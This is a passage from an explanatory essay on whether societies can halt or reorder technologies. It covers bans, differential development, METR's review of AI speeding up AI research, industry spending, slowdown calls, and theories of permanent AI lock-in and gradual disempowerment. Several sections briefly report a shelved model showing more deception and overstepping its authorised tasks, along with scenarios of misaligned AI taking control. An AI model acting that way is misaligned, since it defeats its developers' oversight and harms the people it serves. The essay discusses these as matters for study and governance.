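| Cloning and edited babies | Small and slow | Fertility treatment, screening | Many clinics | Hard |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Mirror molecules | A few laboratories, so far | Hard |
| Printing press | Large | Hand copying | Printers in many towns | Hard |
| Textile machinery | Large | Hand spinning | Exporters and emigrants | Hard |
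| Strong encryption | Large | Weak encryption | Anyone with a computer | Nearly impossible |

The entries are rough judgements, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects of four features. Still, a large advantage alone doesn't determine whether a technology spreads, since nuclear weapons offer the largest in the table and few countries have them. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. Encryption, by contrast, is a set of instructions that anyone can copy for free. Where a breach is hard to detect, as with biological weapons, a ban may remain in force while a member breaks it for twenty years.

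How easily societies can stop a technology seems to depend less on how many countries it harms than on how many producers it has. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* points out that a government can deal with asbestos or leaded petrol at home, whereas CFCs harm the whole planet and call for collective action. Yet the CFC treaty worked better than almost any other, probably because a fairly small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs.

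Social norms can also slow or stop a technology. AI Impacts thinks a company that had infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would have lost its standing in medicine, a heavier penalty than a fine. Norms are easiest to set early, when a field is small and a few prestigious scientists can sway it. Research on cooling the planet was close to taboo until a climate journal published on the subject in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Past disasters help sustain norms. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, still cite Fukushima.

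Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of technology, reaches a compatible view in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He finds that individual countries have held back most readily when a technology would take a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, the intermediate steps offered no profit, and one institution controlled the work.

### If everything comes eventually, the order may still be open

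Even if societies can refuse a technology today, a determinist can still argue that each refusal is only a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of this idea. It holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flying or curing an infection, not particular designs. It also sets no date, so a thousand-year ban would not contradict it.

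Whether the conjecture is plausible depends on how the pressure on a ban changes over time. A ban with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, and it will almost certainly fail within a thousand years. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the ban has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, though it will probably fail within a thousand years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and steadily halves every 25 years, because norms harden or better alternatives appear, the ban has about a 70 percent chance of lasting forever. The conjecture assumes that the temptation to break a ban never fades in this way.

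In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that any ban could be enforced perfectly. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be fatal with something like a self-replicating machine. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, because a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar.

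Changing the order in which technologies arrive can take much less than banning one. If a dangerous technology would arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 25, people would be exposed for five years. If work on the danger goes 10 percent slower and work on the defence 15 percent faster, the danger arrives after about 22.2 years and the defence after about 21.7, so the defence comes first. Drago gives renewable energy as a real example, because governments paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal. Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, want the United States to speed up beneficial and defensive technologies in much the same way.

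The most awkward objection is that people often can't tell which technologies are defensive. A shield against missiles sounds protective, but a country that has one may feel safer striking first. Nielsen adds that the order of development can matter, so a shield built before long-range missiles spread might have quite different effects from one built afterwards. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Judgements about which technologies are protective can also change quickly. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way today.

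Some technologies are harder to classify than others. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft are easy to classify, and most vaccines are nearly as clear. Bans require the same kind of foresight, and so does doing nothing, which leaves profit and rivalry to determine the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen's modest remedy is to have independent people judge each technology repeatedly as it develops, and he admits that he has no satisfying conclusion about whether the category is sound.

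### Abandoned technologies leave few traces

Edward Teller, co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, also planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States gave up on radiological "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet leadership turned down a national computer network. Such projects are little known, and people who come across them tend to assume that they could never have worked. This makes the course of technology look more inevitable than it was. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment and says that many need much more analysis.

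Lists of abandoned technologies are biased because a compiler looking for restraint may include plain failures. Nuclear aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and by the time engineers had made progress, long-range missiles could do the same job. The early electric car often appears on such lists as a technology that people rejected as a matter of taste, although the limits of its batteries are enough to explain its failure. Telling restraint from failure requires letters and minutes that show why people stopped, and many of those papers are still secret for weapons projects.

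Secrecy can also hide a failure to stop. Until the 1990s, a historian might reasonably have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it had continued its program.

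## Artificial intelligence, its present steering and permanent lock-in

Outsiders struggle to judge how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing because a few companies hold the best evidence. This is a milder version of the problem posed by the Soviet Union, which hid its biological weapons programme for years after it signed the ban. In August 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave access to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Over eleven weeks METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

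### AI that helps to build AI

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index combining scores from many tests, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

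METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Arthur's increasing returns depend on buyers, but AI speeds up work on its own successor regardless of who buys it.

What happens next depends on whether the speed-up compounds. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the following three years bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, they bring fourteen. The two cases look identical after the first year because each has brought two years of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that what she calls "naive" extrapolation of a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious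 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models.

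METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This would be a problem for any agreement to slow down, because inspectors would need to see exactly what AI companies' rivals most want to copy. The monitors in Ostrom's villages didn't have this problem, since they watched cows and fishing spots that everyone could already see.

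### Three trillion dollars of promises

Companies have also signed contracts that will be expensive to leave. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total in July was nearly $2.4 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

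IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's October count, breaks the total down into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta owes more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centres whose leases haven't begun, and some of those payments run for 30 years. The totals are rough because they include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's content licences, and leave out existing leases and debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also arrived at roughly $3 trillion for a different group of seven companies, on top of $770 billion of debt and leases already on their balance sheets.

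These promises bind the companies more tightly than committed emissions bind the owner of a coal plant, because a landlord or an electricity supplier can take Meta to court. The spending also gives companies a financial interest in keeping the boom going. Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, but the building boom has pushed both into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their businesses bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier. It expects to recover by 2028 and plans until then to rely partly on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers, which gives those firms a stake in the boom too. Any of these companies would lose heavily from a rule that left its buildings idle.

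But the contracts are for buildings, electricity and chips, and they don't specify what kind of AI will run on the chips, who may use it or for what. They are strong evidence that a great deal of computing power will arrive soon, but only weak evidence of how AI will be designed and used. They also don't guarantee that the investors will profit. Many people who bought shares in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost their money, although the lines they paid for remained.

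In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) connect this kind of investment to path dependence. They argue that concentrated power, market pressure, weak regulation and secrecy reinforce one another, so that societies build AI into farming, oil extraction and waste management before anyone has checked the wider effects. Google's emissions in 2024, for example, were 51 percent higher than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency. The study draws on published literature and six interviews, so it shows how such a cycle could work but not how strong it is. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker want companies to pass a standard assessment of a system's whole life cycle before they release it, which goes further than any measure taken so far.

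### What the steering binds anyone to do

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company holding back a model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, which means whether a system does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision changed which model the public got and when, but it rested entirely on OpenAI's own standard, which the company can rewrite and no competitor has to follow.

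American voters have made legally binding decisions about data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 they sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted across ten states. The measures restrict construction, but each applies only within its own borders, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Their votes can move a data centre or make it more expensive, but they do not directly affect what AI systems do.

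The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, concerns the systems themselves. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and a company could justify skipping a test by saying it wasn't appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

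On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the club of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact doesn't exist yet, so it binds nobody. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

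Agreements that start weak can become stronger. The Montreal Protocol began modestly, but it included dates, quantities and a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, which its parties could later tighten. The Paris Call has none of these.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reports that 64 percent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent think development is too slow. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so the poll shows what people would prefer but not what they would sacrifice for it. Someone who wants slower development may still use AI at work every day, much as most TikTok users on American campuses kept the app even though they would have paid to have it switched off for everyone.

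In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). On 12 September, days after an employee had resigned over safety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

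Eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. Murphy and Schmachtenberger make the same selection argument about fire and farming. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), which introduces his later essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent, asks whether he has changed his doctrine. He may have changed less than it seems. He called for independent auditors and worldwide rules, and wanting a joint slowdown is consistent with refusing to stop alone.

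Only a handful of companies lead the field, which ought to make an agreement easier to negotiate than one among a thousand herdsmen. But being few doesn't give them a selfish reason to hold back, because most of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on people outside the companies. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the leaders' agreement a rare moment but notes that other forces still push for acceleration. The leases are one of these forces, and the companies that supply much of the world's computing power kept signing contracts in the seven weeks after the call.

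Governments could require what companies won't do voluntarily, but they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law takes three years to pass, then at the pace METR measured, AI advances as much in that time as it would have in nearly six years at the old rate. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because the period in which change is easy ends sooner while people learn about the effects no faster.

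A *New York Times* editorial took a more hopeful view: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". Mudd quotes and disputes this claim in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. She thinks the difficulty lies in deciding, because a society must first grasp the danger. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can build things whose consequences they cannot imagine. Photographs can show a burning city but not human extinction, which may explain why few people treat the danger as urgent. But with 64 percent already uneasy, the larger obstacle seems to be that no institution yet turns unease into a rule that binds every leading company at once.

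### A definition of permanent lock-in

So far this is ordinary lock-in, which a large enough effort can undo. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI could allow a kind that nobody could ever undo. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having a serious chance.

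The definition is based on knowledge about the outcome, so it can apply even while things keep changing. Human extinction counts, although it is an event. A race for dominance between the United States and China would also count if the winner's identity determined which kinds of society were possible a thousand years later, even if the winner's government kept changing. Lock-in can also be good, as in a world that could never again lose democracy.

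Finnveden and his co-authors compare five views of the far future. The first is that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years. The second is that competition will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces fastest, and the third is that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. If any of these three is right, the outcome is predictable today. The fourth view is that the future will never become predictable. They defend the fifth, which is that people can stabilise a society for millions of years, but in many different forms. Which form lasts would then be path-dependent, because it depends on what happens early.

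### Institutions that never change their minds

Their mechanism depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It does not require AI more capable than that. Institutions drift today because they rely on people, who die, have their own aims and pass on the founders' wishes imperfectly. If machines could do all the work, each of these causes of drift would have a possible remedy.

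The first remedy is exact storage. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, but an AGI that understood the drafters' values could answer directly. Engineers could keep identical copies of it in many places and repair any damage with the error-correcting codes computers already use. The second remedy is to reset the AI, because systems that learn on the job might slowly change their goals. For any important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its verdict.

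The third remedy is a vote among many copies. Suppose that each copy's goals have drifted enough to give a wrong verdict one time in ten, independently of the others. A majority of three copies is then wrong about 3 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven only about once in 3,400 decisions. But if all the copies share a flaw from their original training, they will agree on the wrong answer and the vote will not catch it. Voting is proposed only against drift that is effectively random.

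An institution like this would also need protection from enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set one up together, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. Its AI workers would far outnumber any opponents, and it would only need to watch others closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival of similar strength. The remaining threats would be aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy and changes in the universe.

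The authors claim only that all this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they allow that people might choose never to set up something they couldn't later change. They also concede that engineers don't yet know how to give an AI system the intended goals reliably. If nobody solves that problem and companies keep building more capable systems anyway, the authors expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge. They give little attention to a third possibility, that people might find the systems too unreliable to trust with power and never hand it over, in which case neither kind of lock-in would happen.

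### MacAskill's reply to the "wash-out" objection

Many people who care about the far future doubt that anything done now, except preventing extinction, can predictably improve it. They say the effects of everything else will eventually fade. In Paul David's terms, they treat history as an ergodic process, whose long-run odds don't depend on where it started. The philosopher William MacAskill responds to this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

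He first argues that human extinction probably wouldn't leave this part of the cosmos without a civilisation forever. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances are one half, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who believed that civilisations can't be compared would therefore have to value preventing extinction about 75 percent less. They would also have no reason to fear an AI takeover, since they couldn't compare an AI civilisation with ours either.

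MacAskill's second reply is that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He describes several developments that could settle history, in addition to the AGI-run institutions that he takes from Finnveden and his co-authors:

- Rulers could live for ever. Had Stalin been able to copy his own mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the police, the army and the Politburo with copies of himself.
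- Those in power could design the minds that come after them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and a regime whose citizens' loyalty comes from their design has no need to spy on them.
- One country or alliance could become dominant, because rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. It would then face no competitor that might force it to change.
- Defence could become much easier than attack, especially between star systems, so that whoever settled a place first would keep it.
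- Inventors could run out of important things to invent, and new technology would stop upsetting old powers.

A less obvious part of his case concerns power that begins small. A government that is very likely to hold on for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose that the first term lasts ten years and each later term lasts twice as long as the one before:

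| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 150 years | After 1,270 years | After 10,230 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 22% | under 0.001% | practically none |
| 0.1% every year | 86% | 28% | 0.004% |
| 10% in each term | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 10% in the first term, then half as much in each later one | 82% | 81% | 81% |

As with bans, a steady yearly risk, even a tiny one, always ends the regime eventually, and in that case the wash-out objection is right. In the third row, the yearly risk has to halve each time the term doubles. The regime has a good chance of lasting forever only in the last row, where the risk falls faster still. No government in history has achieved a fall in risk like those in the last two rows, so the case for permanent lock-in depends on AI making one possible for the first time.

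Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or human disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be the worst possible, scored 0, or the best possible, scored 100, the variance would be 50 squared, or 2,500, and a fall of a third would leave about 1,667.

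That number is consistent with two very different centuries. In one, people in 2100 could give odds of about 79 to 21 on which future was coming. In the other, there is a one-in-three chance that something settles everything before then and a two-in-three chance that nothing is settled. The first would be a steady narrowing that people might notice and resist partway, while the second would be a gamble. A government can't tell from the estimate alone which to prepare for.

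### Losing influence without a takeover

This kind of lock-in requires someone who wants it, but in 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described another route, gradual disempowerment, that does not. In this scenario, AI systems become better than human experts at one job after another, and people hand over the work for ordinary reasons. A company that lets AI set prices and hire suppliers undercuts one that waits for a committee, so other companies follow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the effects they expected. People lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated culture crowds out what people make and may exploit their weaknesses. A government run by AI works efficiently but has no real place for citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and at some point the process becomes effectively irreversible.

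Haff's argument that the technosphere depends on living, working people helps explain why this might not correct itself. That dependence has protected people, since even a harsh government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If machines can do that work, governments and companies can keep running without looking after anyone. Each step in replacing people would still be voluntary, but any company or ministry that refused would fall behind the others.

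Jedlička objects that the scenario is a new form of technological determinism. Kulveit and his co-authors describe many feedbacks between the economy, culture and politics, but only ones that make the danger worse. Jedlička thinks they leave out people noticing what is happening, disliking it and organising against it. He quotes a historian who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. He expects conflict to arrive early, perhaps before the technology does, because people react to what they think is coming. His term for a break in society set off by the expectation of very advanced AI is "social singularity".

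The November votes on data centres are a small example of the resistance Jedlička predicts, and they are evidence against any account in which people lose their influence without objecting. But he shows only that people will probably resist, not that they will succeed. Workers have won many past conflicts by striking, but a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers, and in Kulveit's scenario people lose that leverage. Timing therefore matters most. Resistance that produces binding rules while employers and states still depend on people could prevent this loss, but the same resistance twenty years after that dependence ended might achieve very little.

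### Reasons to doubt that anything will be permanent

The oldest reason to doubt permanent lock-in is that powers have rivals. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and his co-authors assume a dominant institution without a serious competitor, and MacAskill's argument requires one too, unless defence becomes nearly unbeatable or rivals sign treaties that AI systems enforce. If several powers of similar strength keep competing, none can fix the world's values. Competition would not make people safe, however, because it also drives gradual disempowerment. Rivals that fear falling behind are more likely to hand their decisions to machines.

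Drift is a further reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent. Founders have always tried to bind their successors and have mostly failed. MacAskill thinks the framers of the American constitution may be an exception, since their values have survived for more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". But if values can change that much and still count as locked in, then lock-in is common and less alarming, and if they can't, there is no example of it yet.

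The estimates are also judgements. MacAskill gives no calculation for the figure of a third, and says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He takes his chance of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimate was 77 percent by 2045 when he wrote. People will be able to see whether AGI arrives by 2045, but nobody in 2100 will be able to check whether the variance of the future's value fell by a third, because nobody can observe the futures that didn't happen.

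People have announced irreversible turning points before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable occurred, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism or a single government would control the world's major weapons. He was a careful thinker and the danger was real, but none of the three happened. His reasoning resembles today's in assuming that a contest that seems unstable must end soon. Instead, the rivals went on for decades in an uneasy balance, a possibility he had not listed. Yet the near misses of 1962 and 1983 suggest that he was closer to being right than it seems from the outcome, and someone who gives a disaster a one-in-three chance should expect it not to happen two times out of three.
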